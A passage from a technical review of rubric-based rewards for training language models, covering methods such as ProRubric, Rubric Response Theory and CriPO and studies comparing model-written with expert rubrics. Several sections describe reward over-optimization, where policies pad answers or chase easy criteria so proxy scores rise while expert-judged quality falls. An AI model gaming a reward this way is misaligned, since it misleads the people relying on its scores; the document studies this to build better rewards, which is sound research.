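| ProRubric, plus the same criterion | 43.1 | 35.3 |

Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the loss in appropriateness, while new weights and shorter answers recovered almost nothing. This is good evidence that the rule for combining verdicts matters. The evidence for ProRubric is weaker, because a single overall score from the judge did equally well without any regrouping. With the larger Qwen3-8B, the overall score was slightly ahead (47.6 against 45.8). A version of ProRubric that gave partial credit for each group also did about as well as the all-or-nothing version, so strictness may not be what helps. When the whole rubric was a single group, answers tied in about two thirds of the sampled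 sets.

The paper's results suggest that the medical criteria caused part of the loss, although the paper says they did not. Adding one general criterion, requiring the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the user, recovered almost as much of the loss as the grouping did. The original rubrics seem to have lacked a check that their writers would have wanted.

No policy trained with rubric rewards matched the untrained model's appropriateness. A model trained to imitate example answers did better, reaching 66.3 on appropriateness and about 35 on the rubric score. Each example was the best of six answers according to a rubric, so rubrics could be used to select good answers even though training a policy directly on the summed rubric score made it worse. Imitation also had drawbacks, including a 5.7-point drop on a medical exam.

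The appropriateness scores come from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, not from clinicians. It agreed with physicians slightly less than the average physician did (0.62 against 0.65, where 1 is perfect). In blind comparisons without a rubric, it preferred the untrained model's medical answers in 66% of the pairs with a clear winner, and GPT-5.6-luna did so in 94%. On a set of four general criteria, appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. ProRubric also did slightly worse than the sum on ResearchQA, where a good answer covers a wide range of content.

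### Estimating quality instead of adding points

Yazdani and colleagues replace the sum with a method from educational testing. Item response theory estimates a student's ability from which questions the student got right, and the total number matters less. Their version, Rubric Response Theory (RRT), treats an answer as the student and the criteria as the questions. An answer of quality z meets criterion j with probability

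P(met) = Φ(aⱼ(z − bⱼ))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The difficulty bⱼ is the quality at which an answer has an even chance of meeting the criterion. The discrimination aⱼ determines how steeply the chance rises around that point. A criterion that strong answers meet and weak answers miss has high discrimination, and one that answers meet almost regardless of quality has low discrimination.

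The judge's verdicts are known and the quality is not, so RRT looks for the quality that best explains them. The reward is the value of z that makes the following expression largest:

sum over criteria met of log Φ(aⱼ(z − bⱼ)) + sum over criteria missed of log(1 − Φ(aⱼ(z − bⱼ))) − z²/(2σ²)

The last term is a prior that places most answers' quality near zero, with variance σ², and it keeps a few verdicts from producing an extreme reward.

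This constructed example uses the two plans that each scored 5/10, sets σ to 1 and leaves out the pitfall, which both plans avoid. The difficulties are −0.5 for naming a test, 0.5 for justifying the number of pupils and 1.5 for explaining the assignment. If every discrimination is 1, the plan with only the assignment gets a reward of 0.09 and the plan with the test and number gets 0.63. Raising the assignment criterion's discrimination to 2 changes the rewards to 0.82 and 0.69. RRT breaks the tie in both cases, but only the second result agrees with the expert. Neither calculation uses the weight of 5 she gave the assignment criterion, so a criterion she considers essential has little effect on the reward unless it also separates strong answers from weak ones.

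A small network predicts each criterion's difficulty and discrimination from the prompt and the criterion's text, so RRT can handle unseen rubrics. The network adjusts to the latest verdicts after each training step, because criteria become easier as the policy improves.

With Qwen3.5-4B as the policy, ordinary GRPO with the weighted sum met an average of 73.4% of criteria across four medical, scientific and general datasets, and RRT met 1.7 points more. RRT also gained 1.7 points on the weighted score, even though it ignores the weights. In medicine and science, it gained 2.8 to 5.6 points on the medium, hard and very hard criteria. These results come from one training run per condition. RRT averaged 0.2 points below ordinary GRPO with a second policy and 0.1 points above it with a third, so the benefit may not be general. Answers were shorter with RRT than with the weighted sum in every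 comparison, which is encouraging because padding was a problem in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. But that study also showed that a score based on how many criteria answers meet can rise while the answers get worse, and Yazdani and colleagues used such a score.

The method's main assumption is that all criteria in a rubric measure one underlying quality, and that better answers are always more likely to meet each of them. This assumption fits pitfall criteria badly, because an empty plan avoids an unsupported causal claim that an ambitious plan may well make. A plan can also be rigorous but badly written. The researchers suggest modelling several qualities for rubrics with such trade-offs.

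RRT's clearest practical benefit may be that it needs less judging. A verdict gives the most information when an answer has a roughly even chance of meeting the criterion, and more if the criterion's discrimination is high. RRT therefore estimates the quality of the sampled answers, asks the judge about the most informative remaining criterion, and updates the estimates. With half the criteria judged, its average scores were within 0.1 points of those from ordinary GRPO with all of them judged. Picking half the criteria at random lowered ordinary GRPO's average score by 2.3 points. In medicine and science, RRT cut judging time by about 49% and the time per training step by 24–29%.

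### Criteria met by low-scoring answers

Because GRPO gives every word of an answer the same advantage, even a sensible reward can discourage what a poor answer did well. *CriPO* (Xia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) calls a criterion suppressed if the advantages of the answers that meet it add up to less than zero, or if they add up to exactly zero and no more than half the answers meet it.

Suppose the policy samples four reading-app plans, none of which makes the unsupported claim:

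| Plan | Criteria met | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | assignment, test | 0.8 | +1.35 |
| 2 | assignment, number | 0.7 | +0.58 |
| 3 | test, number | 0.5 | −0.96 |
| 4 | assignment only | 0.5 | −0.96 |

Plans 3 and 4 are the two plans from the compensation example, and GRPO discourages them equally. Plans 2 and 3 justify the number of pupils, and their advantages add up to about −0.4, so GRPO discourages meeting that criterion even though it earns a plan two points. The totals for the assignment and test criteria are about +1.0 and +0.4.

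A criterion's total is negative when the answers that meet it have a lower average score than the whole group. Here plans 2 and 3 average 0.6, compared with 0.625 for the group. Criteria with small weights can most easily have negative totals because they add little to an answer's score, so the other verdicts determine whether the answer scores above or below the average.

The earlier version of the paper, *Enhancing Rubric-based RL via Self-Distillation* (2026), found suppressed criteria in over 57% of samples when training Qwen3-4B on medical prompts, with an average of 1.8 per sample. The current version puts the share at over 25%, with an average of slightly more than 1.2 per affected sample. Its definition of suppression is slightly broader, so the change in definition cannot explain the drop. The lower figure is safer to quote. Neither figure measures how much the policy loses, because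 in small groups some criteria will fall below the average by chance, and the next group may push them up again.

Criterion-distilled policy optimization (CriPO) addresses this by looking for the words that earned the credit. It gives the policy its own low-scoring answer and instructs it to remove or change the parts that meet the suppressed criterion. Words whose probability falls below 0.1 under this instruction are probably the ones that met the criterion. If a better answer in the group also meets it, as plan 2 does, CriPO stops the update from discouraging those words. Otherwise, it gives them a small positive advantage of 0.1.

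CriPO also handles unexplored criteria, which no answer in the group meets. If all four plans had left out the assignment, its weight of 5 would have had no effect on the update. CriPO takes the best answer in the group and identifies which words the policy would favour if it could see the list of unmet criteria. It then trains the policy to favour those words without the list.

In the current version, the two remedies together improved on GRPO by 3.3 points on average with Qwen3-4B and took about 7% more training time. The earlier version reported a gain of only 1.4 points with the same model. In that version, protecting suppressed criteria also made answers longer. The researchers interpret this as deeper reasoning, but the extra length could equally be padding, which *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found in medical answers. CriPO protects each criterion that a poor answer happens to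 meet, whereas ProRubric withholds credit until the answer meets the other criteria in the group.

### Which criteria improved in one training run

Rao and Callison-Burch used Autorubric's separate verdicts as a reward in a small run. They trained Qwen3-4B on 80% of 402 prompts from AdvancedIF, an instruction-following benchmark. The prompts averaged about seven expert-curated yes/no criteria each. Gemini 3 Flash judged the responses, which cost about $12 for 50 steps. If Autorubric made one request per criterion, as it does by default, the $12 paid for roughly 95,000 verdicts at about a hundredth of a cent each.

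On the 81 prompts held out of training, the average score rose from 0.756 to 0.795, and the number of answers that met every criterion rose from 21 to 30. Average length fell by a third, so the gain did not come from longer answers. But the researchers picked the best of ten checkpoints using those same 81 prompts, which makes the gain look larger than it is. When GPT-5.4-mini graded newly written answers from the untrained model and the chosen checkpoint, the gain shrank to 0.023, which could easily be chance (p = 0.24). Scores on training prompts also began to fall after the third of five passes through the data.

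Pass rates improved most on criteria for style, phrasing and format, while some criteria on content and facts remained unmet. This would be expected if a policy earns the easiest points first, since a 4-billion-parameter model can learn to follow a format more easily than it can acquire missing knowledge. The evidence is thin, however, because the researchers sorted the criteria into categories by keyword and calculated the pass rates from only four groups of answers per checkpoint.

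## How much of the expert's judgement the rubric keeps

If the criteria miss what the expert cared about, a policy can earn a high reward under any rule for combining verdicts and still write answers she would reject. Researchers usually study these omissions by comparing a model-written rubric with one an expert wrote for the same prompt.

As a constructed example, suppose a model reads the prompt for the reading-app study, but not the expert's complaints, and writes five criteria:

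| Model-written criterion | Closest criterion in the expert's rubric |
|---|---|
| Names a reading test and when pupils take it | The same |
| States the number of pupils | States and justifies the number of pupils |
| Describes how often pupils use the app | None |
| Includes a plan to get parents' consent | None |
| Gives a timeline | None |

The model's rubric leaves out how pupils get into groups and the causal claim that the design cannot support, the two points with the largest weights in the expert's rubric.

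To detect such a gap, researchers can match the two lists of criteria, compare how the two rubrics rank a set of answers, or check how often a rubric favours the answer that people prefer. They can also edit an answer until it passes one rubric and see whether its score on the other improves. This last test is closest to what happens in training.

### Matching the criteria

Many of these comparisons use HealthBench and its physician-written rubrics. *RubricRAG* (Dhole, 2026) reproduces the 14-criterion rubric for a question from a woman in labour at a small rural health post with no surgical unit. She asks what to do if there are complications. An answer earns 10 points for advising her to work with the staff to arrange immediate transport and 8 for describing common complications. It loses 10 for recommending manoeuvres that a woman in labour could not perform on herself.

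Dhole had Qwen3-14B write rubrics for 300 HealthBench conversations and compared them with the physicians' rubrics. A small judge model rated the similarity of each model-written criterion to each physician-written one from 0 to 9, and each criterion kept its highest score. Precision is the average of these scores over the model's criteria, divided by 9, and recall is the same calculation over the physicians' criteria. F1 combines the two as Keypoint-F1 does.

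Qwen3-14B scored 0.52 without any examples. Dhole's method, RubricRAG, finds the 20 most similar conversations that already have physicians' rubrics and adds those rubrics to the prompt, which raised the score to 0.57. A rubric whose criteria were all loosely related to the physicians', at 5 out of 9 each, would score 0.56, so a score of 0.57 does not mean that the rubrics contain 57% of what the physicians asked for.

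The result also depends on what counts as a match. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (Skalnes, Price and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with rubrics from three newer models. F1 was around 0.5 with Dhole's similarity ratings and as low as 0.1 when two criteria counted as a match only if one logically implied the other.

Overlap in wording can also hide a serious mistake in the points. The rubric that Qwen3-14B wrote without examples for the woman in labour has ten criteria, and five of them have negative points even though they describe good behaviour. One takes 5 points from an answer that avoids suggesting home management of complications without professional care. If a judge applied the rubric literally, an answer that did everything right would earn 17 points, lose 17 and score zero. Dhole describes this rubric as short and generic but does not mention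 the reversed signs. The same mistake across many rubrics probably explains why physicians' own answers averaged −0.035 on the rubrics written without examples but 0.366 on the physicians' rubrics.

### Ranking the same answers

Two rubrics can be worded differently and still give high scores to the same answers, so researchers also score the same answers with both and correlate the scores. The Spearman correlation is 1 when both rubrics rank the answers in the same order. In Dhole's test on physicians' answers, it was 0.43 for rubrics written without examples and 0.55 for RubricRAG.

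High overlap did not guarantee high correlation. Dhole also trained Qwen3-14B with GRPO, partly rewarding it for writing rubrics similar to the physicians'. Overlap rose from 0.52 to 0.55, but the correlation fell from 0.43 to 0.33. Fine-tuning the model directly on physicians' rubrics instead lowered the overlap to 0.48 and raised the correlation to 0.46.

Correlation also has a weakness, because it depends on which answers the researchers rank. Suppose eight models of very different strength each write a plan for the reading-app study. The strongest would probably include a timeline and explain how they assign pupils, and the weakest would do neither. The model-written rubric would then rank the plans much as the expert does, even though it has no item on assignment. A policy trained on that rubric can learn to add the timeline without explaining the assignment, and the rubric's ranking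 would then no longer match the expert's.

### Clinicians and a model on 823 encounters

*Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* compares rankings from clinicians' rubrics with rankings from a model's rubrics. Canvas Medical, which makes the AI scribe the study evaluates, funded the work and employs several of the researchers.

Clinicians wrote their rubrics in a way that is close to turning a critique into criteria. For each case, a clinician read the transcript and the patient's record, compared three to five notes, chose the best and the worst, and then wrote the criteria. A judge used the new rubric to score each of those two notes three times. The researchers accepted the rubric only if the best note's lowest score was higher than the worst note's highest score.

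Only 3,060 of 5,797 rubrics passed this test. Some of the rest may be unfinished drafts, but clinicians seem to have often struggled to express their preference in a form that a judge could reproduce, even for the two notes they considered furthest apart. They found treatment plans, attribution of statements to the right speaker, and patients' emotions hardest to turn into criteria. One reviewer described some differences between notes as "a distinction without meaningful difference". The acceptance test had already removed every rubric that failed to separate the best and worst notes, so a large gap between them was likely, yet the paper presents the median gap of 83% as evidence that the rubrics work.

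OpenAI's o3 then wrote one rubric per case from the same transcript and record, but its rubrics did not have to pass the acceptance test. The researchers used each case's three rubrics, two by clinicians and one by o3, to rank ten notes from each of seven versions of the scribe. They used Kendall's tau, which compares the order of every pair of notes, to measure how closely the rankings agreed. A tau of 0.42 means that two rubrics put about 71% of pairs in the same order, ignoring ties.

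| Scribe versions | Median score of the notes | Agreement between two clinicians | Agreement between a clinician and o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 83–84% | 0.47–0.57 | 0.34–0.44 |
| 5 to 7 | 94–95% | 0.38–0.43 | 0.42–0.46 |

For the later versions, o3 agreed with a clinician as well as another clinician did, or slightly better. A clinician's rubric took about 18 minutes and cost an estimated $29.50, whereas o3's cost about $0.02.

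*Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* gives two reasons for the change. The first is convincing. As the notes improved, their scores bunched near the maximum and became harder to rank, which lowered the clinicians' agreement with each other. The second, that the model's rubrics improved, is unconvincing because o3 wrote only one rubric per case and the researchers applied the same rubrics to every version, so only the notes changed.

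Some of the agreement also comes from the criteria that every rubric had to include, one on completeness and another on not repeating what the chart already contained. A typical rubric had five criteria, so any two rubrics for a case shared much of their content. When most notes do well on everything else, these two criteria may decide much of the ranking. The researchers caution that two rubrics can rank notes identically while emphasizing different clinical qualities. When a rubric is used as a reward, that difference in emphasis matters more than the ranking, because the policy learns from whatever the criteria emphasize.

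### Predicting which answer people prefer

Preference accuracy can be measured without an expert rubric. A judge scores two answers with the rubric being tested, and researchers check whether the higher-scoring answer is the one people chose. Two preference-accuracy results in the survey by Chen and colleagues are strong evidence against model-written rubrics.

According to the survey, replacing model-written rubrics with human-annotated ones improved the accuracy of leading models by an average of 27% on 1,147 difficult pairs of answers. This is the same number of pairs as in *RubricBench* (2026), whose experts wrote yes/no criteria for each pair after seeing only the instruction, not the answers. The survey does not specify whether the gain is 27 percentage points or 27% of the starting accuracy. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) tested six ways of generating rubrics on the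 same pairs, and the best was right on 59.8% of the pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.10. Starting from 59.8%, a gain of 27 points would bring accuracy to about 87%, and a relative gain of 27% would bring it to about 76%.

The gain is substantial on either reading, but *RubricBench* favours pairs in which superficial features, such as length or formatting, make the worse answer look better. Chen and colleagues note that model-written rubrics tend to reward these features and neglect unstated requirements such as feasibility and safety. The gain is therefore probably smaller on ordinary pairs. The experts' rubrics also did not come from critiques, since the experts had no answers to criticize.

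The survey takes its second figure from a 2026 paper by Shen and colleagues. On JudgeBench, a benchmark of answer pairs, GPT-4o chose the better answer 55.6% of the time without a rubric and 42.9% of the time with rubrics that a model had written without further refinement. The second result is worse than guessing, so the rubrics appear to have made GPT-4o favour the worse answer, unless ties counted as errors. As a remedy, the paper proposes recursive rubric decomposition (RRD), which splits broad criteria into finer ones and removes those that are redundant or misaligned. Chen and colleagues conclude that rubrics below a certain quality are worse than none. One judge on one benchmark is weak evidence for a general threshold, and GPT-4o was already barely better than chance without a rubric.

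Training results are more favourable to model-written rubrics. In Gunjal and colleagues' experiment, rubrics that a model wrote from reference answers worked as well as those written by physicians.

### Do checklists help a judge at all?

*Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues, 2025) tested checklists that GPT-4o wrote in six ways. Eight judge models, ranging from a 7-billion-parameter model to GPT-4o, used the checklists to choose the better answer in 885 pairs from the LLMBar dataset and to rate 250 answers from InFoBench from 1 to 5. The paper also tested using a checklist only when a judge gave inconsistent verdicts over ten attempts without one.

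Checklists usually helped judges choose between answers. Having no checklist was the worst option for six of the eight judges, and using one selectively made a significant difference in 20 of 48 combinations of judge and checklist. When judges rated answers, selective use made no significant difference in any of the 48 combinations. For at least seven of the eight judges, both the best and the worst options for rating were checklists (for the eighth, the paper lists the same method as best and worst). A checklist can therefore help or harm a rating, and no single way of writing it worked best for every judge.

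The researchers then removed items one at a time to see which removals brought the scores of a small judge model, Qwen2.5-7B, closer to human scores. In checklists that had lowered agreement with people, about 40% of the items were harmful by this test. But when they read a sample of the harmful items, they considered more than 85% usable, and 77% of the usable ones also appeared in checklists written by people. The researchers suggest that people's overall ratings don't consistently follow the criteria people write down.

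This is plausible, but noise could produce a similar result. The effects of single items were small, and if they were purely random, about half the items would look harmful. The human ratings were also unreliable, with a correlation among the three expert annotators of 0.35 on the easier half of InFoBench and 0.52 on the harder half. So a checklist with all the right criteria can still seem to lower a judge's agreement with people.

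### Editing an answer until it passes

Overlap, ranking and preference accuracy all leave the answers as they are, whereas a policy in training changes its answers to raise the score. Skalnes and colleagues imitate this change directly. They take an answer and ask the model that wrote it to make the smallest edits needed to meet every criterion of one rubric. Then they check how many more criteria of the other rubric the edited answer meets:

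upward transfer = (criteria met after the edit − criteria met before) / (criteria missed before)

They also run the test in reverse, with edits that make the answer fail every criterion:

downward transfer = (criteria met before the edit − criteria met after) / (criteria met before)

The criteria in both formulas belong to the rubric that the edit did not target. The researchers sum the counts over all prompts before dividing.

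The reading-app rubrics show how upward and downward transfer can differ. Suppose a plan names a reading test and its dates, makes no unsupported claim, and gives the number of pupils without justifying it. It meets two of the expert's four criteria, counting the absence of unsupported claims as one. To pass the model-written rubric, the plan needs only a timeline, a consent form and a note on how often pupils use the app. With these added, it still does not explain the assignment or justify the number, so upward transfer is 0 out of 2. To fail the model-written rubric, the plan must lose its reading test, which the expert also wanted, so downward transfer is 1 out of 2.

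The experiment used 105 HealthBench prompts, 15 from each of the benchmark's seven themes and none from its hardest subset. Qwen3.8-27B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Claude Opus 5 each wrote rubrics from the prompts alone. GPT-5.6-Terra wrote the answers and edited them, and Gemini 3.8 Flash judged every criterion by majority vote over three attempts.

By the usual measures, all three sets of rubrics looked mediocre but usable. Their scores for overlap, correlation and telling good answers from bad ones were between 0.3 and 0.75, with few significant differences between the three models. On overlap, for example, Opus 5 was only 0.02 ahead of Qwen. The edits gave a different result:

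| Edit to the answer | Rubric used to measure the effect | Effect | Length after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the model's rubric | Physicians' | Gains 0–11% of the criteria it missed | 146% |
| Pass the physicians' rubric | Model's | Little or no gain | 123% |
| Fail the model's rubric | Physicians' | Loses 55–70% of the criteria it met | 42% |
| Fail the physicians' rubric | Model's | Loses 40–65% of the criteria it met | 62% |

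Answers edited to pass all of Qwen's criteria did no better on the physicians' rubrics. Answers edited to pass Opus 5's rubrics met 11% of the physicians' criteria they had previously missed, the only improvement on the physicians' rubrics that was significantly above zero. Edits that made answers worse carried over to the physicians' rubrics far more.

Editing answers for one criterion at a time showed a similar pattern. When GPT-5.6-Terra's answer missed a model-written criterion, editing the answer to meet it changed none of the physicians' verdicts in 82–87% of cases. When the answer already met the criterion, editing it to no longer do so left the verdicts unchanged in only 47–57% of cases. The criteria that answers already met were also closer in meaning to the physicians' criteria, at about 4.5 out of 9 compared with 3.5 for the missed ones. A likely explanation is that a strong model's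 answer already contains the obvious points that any sensible rubric requires, while the two rubrics differ on the less obvious points it lacks.

Some of the asymmetry comes from how the edits work. To make an answer fail a whole rubric, GPT-5.6-Terra cut it to about half its length, and losing half its text will make an answer do worse on almost any rubric. A control that deleted the same amount of text at random would have shown how much of the loss this explains. The single-criterion edits are better evidence, because those that removed a criterion left 92% of the text.

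The experiment also did not use the physicians' weights, so adding a trivial point counted as much as adding an urgent warning. The edits were meant to be minimal, so they may only mention a topic that a trained policy would learn to discuss properly. Upward transfer might therefore be larger in training than in this test. The asymmetry appeared in answers from most of the other models tested, but not in those from Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Grok 4.20.

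### What this means for a reward

A developer who uses a rubric to watch for declining quality after a software update mostly needs downward transfer. Reinforcement learning also needs upward transfer, because training pushes the policy toward changes that raise its score. If those changes do not also satisfy the expert, the reward increases while the answers stay the same or get worse. The best model for writing rubrics may therefore differ between the two uses. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's rubrics were the most sensitive to answers getting worse by the physicians' standards, but only Opus 5's led to significantly better answers.

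In their test of the clinicians' checklist, Zhou and colleagues made notes worse but not better. The acceptance test in the 823-case study checks only whether a rubric separates a good note from a bad one. Neither test shows whether a note written to satisfy the criteria would please the clinician.

Downward transfer can still help a policy early in training. If some sampled answers leave out basic points that both rubrics require, even a generic rubric will push the policy away from those answers. Once nearly every answer includes the basics, the remaining differences in reward come from the criteria on which the model and the expert disagree. On this reasoning, a generated rubric should help for a while and then stop, sooner for a strong policy than for a weak one.

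### Training on generated rubrics, testing on physicians'

Tkachenko and colleagues, at the company Handshake AI, report an experiment that seems to contradict the editing test. Their method, Rubricon, produces a rubric for each prompt by repeated checking against sample answers:

1. GPT-5.1 writes five rubrics after reading sample answers and any available expert material. For HealthBench, this material is an answer that a physician wrote. The method keeps the rubric whose criteria best separate GPT-5.1's answers from those of a much weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B.
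2. The model adds criteria from the rejected drafts and from requirements in the prompt. It also writes deliberately bad answers that the rubric might overlook, and an answer that tries to meet every criterion. A reviewer that has not seen the rubric looks for faults and omissions in these answers, and the model turns them into new criteria.
3. The method removes a criterion if the weak model passes it noticeably more often than the strong one, or if an evasive answer could satisfy it.

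The second and third steps run twice. To test the rubrics, the researchers used them to rank eight answers per prompt, from models that had not contributed sample answers, and compared the order with the order from expert rubrics. The average correlation over four benchmarks was 0.36 for a first draft, 0.41 after one round and 0.43 after two, compared with 0.39 for RRD. The largest gain in the first round, from 0.362 to 0.388, came from using the deliberately bad answers, which fits the evidence that it helps to write criteria after seeing actual faults. On HealthBench, the final correlation was 0.39, still a weak match with the physicians.

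No expert judges quality at any stage. The method assumes that GPT-5.1's answers are better than Llama's and looks for criteria that separate them. If both models' answers omit something a physician would insist on, a criterion for it does not separate them, and including it makes a rubric less likely to be selected. The criterion is added later only if a model flags the omission.

The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B with GRPO on 1,204 HealthBench prompts, using rubrics from either Rubricon or RRD as the reward. They then scored its answers to 500 other prompts with the physicians' rubrics. The model trained with Rubricon scored 20.5% higher than before training and 4.5% higher than the one trained with RRD. The published figures imply scores of about 0.61 before training, 0.70 with RRD and 0.73 with Rubricon. The 0.03 difference between the methods persisted when two other judges graded the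 same answers. Each method apparently had one training run, so repeating the runs might change the gap.

Generated rubrics therefore improved answers by the physicians' standard, and by far more than the editing test would suggest. A 9-billion-parameter model probably misses many basic points on which model and physician agree, while GPT-5.6-Terra misses fewer. Training can also change a whole answer, whereas the editing test allowed only minimal changes. Rubricon also had the advantage of being given a physician's answer to each prompt, while the rubrics in the editing test were written from the prompt alone. No study has separated these explanations. The editing test's asymmetry also appeared with some smaller models' answers, so the policy's weakness may explain only part of the difference.

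It is also hard to say how much of the physicians' judgement the generated rubrics kept, because Tkachenko and colleagues did not train a policy on the physicians' own rubrics. If such a policy had scored 0.74, the generated rubrics would have lost almost nothing, whereas a score of 0.85 would mean that Rubricon captured about half of the possible gain.

### Whose judgement the rubric keeps

These comparisons treat one expert's rubric as the right answer, but experts disagree. In the 823-case study, two clinicians' rubrics put 69–79% of pairs of notes in the same order, depending on the version of the scribe. Each rubric had to match only its own author's choice of best and worst note, so it could preserve that clinician's judgement perfectly and still contradict a colleague's on about a quarter of pairs. If a model's rubric agrees with a clinician about as often as a colleague does, it may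 have captured the judgement clinicians share, but it can't have captured both clinicians' individual judgements.

Every way of combining several experts' criteria loses something. Suppose two experts review reading-app plans. One wants pupils assigned to groups individually, and the other wants whole classes assigned together because classmates might share the app. Each gives her preferred design 5 points, and their rubrics are otherwise identical. If the reward is the average of the two rubrics, both designs earn the same, so GRPO doesn't train the policy to prefer either one. Plans' scores then depend mainly on the shared criteria, so averaging tends to remove the specialist knowledge on which the experts differ. Using only one expert's rubric gives a clear signal but trains the policy to one person's preferences. The original criterion, which only requires the plan to state how it assigns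 pupils, would satisfy both experts and leave the choice to the policy.

Most methods in this field resolve disagreement by following the majority or the average. The coverage measure for the clinical-notes checklist favours complaints that many clinicians made. The human scores in Furuhashi and colleagues' rating test are rounded averages of three annotators' ratings, so ratings of 1, 3 and 5 produce the same label as three ratings of 3.

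Combining experts without resolving their disagreement can leave a rubric that contradicts itself. The physicians' rubric for the woman in labour gives 7 points for saying that walking, staying hydrated and light pressure may help in a prolonged labour, but takes away 10 for advising light abdominal pressure to stimulate contractions. An answer that mentions light pressure could meet both criteria and lose 3 points overall. The criteria may come from two physicians, or from one who had different situations in mind. Tkachenko and colleagues left out one benchmark's chemistry questions because of faults in the expert rubrics, including vague criteria and inconsistent demands for numerical precision.

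Model-written rubrics do not avoid the problem, because they reflect the preferences of the model that wrote them. Chen and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Siro and colleagues, who found that rubrics from the same model are consistent with one another but differ considerably between models. A developer who replaces expert rubrics with a model's therefore adopts that model's standard, perhaps without noticing.

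Experts may not follow their own criteria. Dhole found that physicians' answers scored an average of 0.366 on HealthBench, using rubrics that physicians had written. Skalnes and colleagues found that, under these rubrics, a physician's answer outscored one written to satisfy an unrelated rubric only about 60% of the time. A rubric writer probably lists everything a complete answer could include, while a doctor replying to a patient has to choose what matters most. Training on the list rewards a policy for including everything, which may be part of why the medical answers in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* grew so long.

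## Rubrics compared with other ways of using the same expert feedback

A developer can turn critiques into a rubric, put them in the judge's prompt as worked examples, or fine-tune the judge on them. Ye and Benton tried all three, and tracked the expert's opinion of the policy's answers while the policy trained on a score that was cheaper to obtain. Their experiment is probably the most direct published test of how much useful feedback is lost when critiques are turned into a rubric.

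### Two tasks and a stand-in for the expert

In the first task, Qwen3-8B receives a topic of one to five words and writes a story of about 1,000 words. The expert is Claude Opus 4.1, which writes a detailed critique, reasons about the score and then gives a number from 0 to 100. In the second task, Claude Haiku 4.5 receives a proposal for research on AI alignment and plans the best first experiment, which a single researcher should be able to finish in about a week. The expert for this task is Claude Opus 4.5.

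In each task, the judge is the same small model as the policy. The judge's score is the proxy reward, and the score the expert would give is the expert reward.

Ye and Benton first trained each policy directly on the expert's scores, which took on the order of 100,000 assessments. The average expert reward rose by 39 points for stories and 18 for research plans. They then expressed every other method's gain as a share of this one, the performance gap recovered:

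performance gap recovered = (gain in expert reward with the method) / (gain in expert reward from training on the expert's own scores)

A method that improves the stories by 13 points therefore recovers a third of the gap. The size of the gap depends partly on the researchers' judgement, because they stopped the direct training by hand when the policy started to collapse into writing much the same thing every time.

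They also trained each policy on the weak judge alone, using the expert's grading prompt but none of its feedback. The expert reward rose at first, then fell while the judge's scores kept rising, a pattern called over-optimization. At its best point, this baseline recovered 8% of the gap with Qwen and 39% with Haiku.

### Advantage correlation

A full training run is an expensive way to find out whether a rubric works. Ye and Benton therefore estimate beforehand how well the judge agrees with the expert when it uses the rubric. GRPO only compares answers to the same prompt, so they convert both sets of scores into advantages within each prompt and correlate those:

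advantage correlation = average over prompts of [ mean(A_expert × A_judge) / (σ(A_expert) × σ(A_judge)) ]

The mean and the standard deviations σ are taken over the answers to one prompt. A constructed example shows why this matters. Suppose the policy writes three plans for the reading-app study and three for a harder study:

| Prompt | Expert's scores | Judge's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Reading app | 60, 50, 40 | 70, 75, 80 |
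| Harder study | 30, 20, 10 | 40, 45, 50 |

Across all six plans, the expert's and the judge's scores have a correlation of 0.72, because both give higher scores to the reading-app plans. Within each prompt, though, the judge ranks the plans in the reverse of the expert's order, so the advantage correlation is −1. Training on this judge would teach the policy to write plans the expert likes less.

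The measure comes from a simple approximation. Suppose one training step changes the probability of each answer in proportion to the judge's advantage for it. The average expert reward then changes by about

η × mean(R_expert × A_judge)

where η is the size of the step. The judge's advantages average zero for each prompt, so this is positive when the answers the judge places above average tend to be the ones the expert scores higher.

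The approximation holds only for small steps. In the Qwen runs it mostly predicted gains, even when the expert reward was falling. Ye and Benton suggest that incoherent, invented or overlong text can make quality collapse suddenly. They also needed around a thousand expert scores to measure the correlation cleanly.

### The training loop with rubrics

1. The current policy writes new answers to training and validation prompts, and the expert critiques and scores them.
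2. The expert model reads ten of the training answers, together with its own assessments and the weak judge's, and writes a rubric.
3. The judge scores 800 validation stories (960 research plans for Haiku) with this rubric, and the researchers calculate the advantage correlation with the expert.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 to get 20 candidate rubrics (10 for Haiku) and keep the three with the highest correlation. The judge uses all three.
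5. The policy trains for 50 steps on the judge's scores, averaged over several gradings of each answer.
6. The expert scores 100 new answers. If the expert reward has not dropped by more than a standard deviation, training continues with step 5. Otherwise, the loop starts again from step 1.

Each rubric is a complete grading prompt that gives every criterion its own points and scoring instructions, and the judge adds up the points to a total between 0 and 100. The judge scores every criterion in one response, so the results may not carry over to rubrics with separate yes/no verdicts. The same model writes the critiques and the rubric, so it doesn't have to interpret someone else's comments, as GPT-4o did with the clinicians'.

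### What each method recovered

| Use of the expert's feedback | Qwen, stories | Haiku, research plans |
|---|---|---|
| None (the judge uses the expert's grading prompt) | 8% | 39% |
| Rewriting the policy's instructions, without training | 0% | 25% |
| Rubrics shared by all prompts | up to 35% | about 35% |
| A rubric for each prompt | minimal gain | no improvement |
| Worked examples shared by all prompts | largely ineffective | largely ineffective |
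| Worked examples for each prompt | about 35% | no improvement |
| Fine-tuning the judge on full critiques and scores | 80–100% | 100% |

With shared rubrics, the Qwen run used about 3,000 expert assessments, roughly 50 times fewer than direct training, and the Haiku run used about 30 times fewer. The rubrics recovered four times as much of the gap as the plain grading prompt for Qwen, but did no better than the plain prompt for Haiku.

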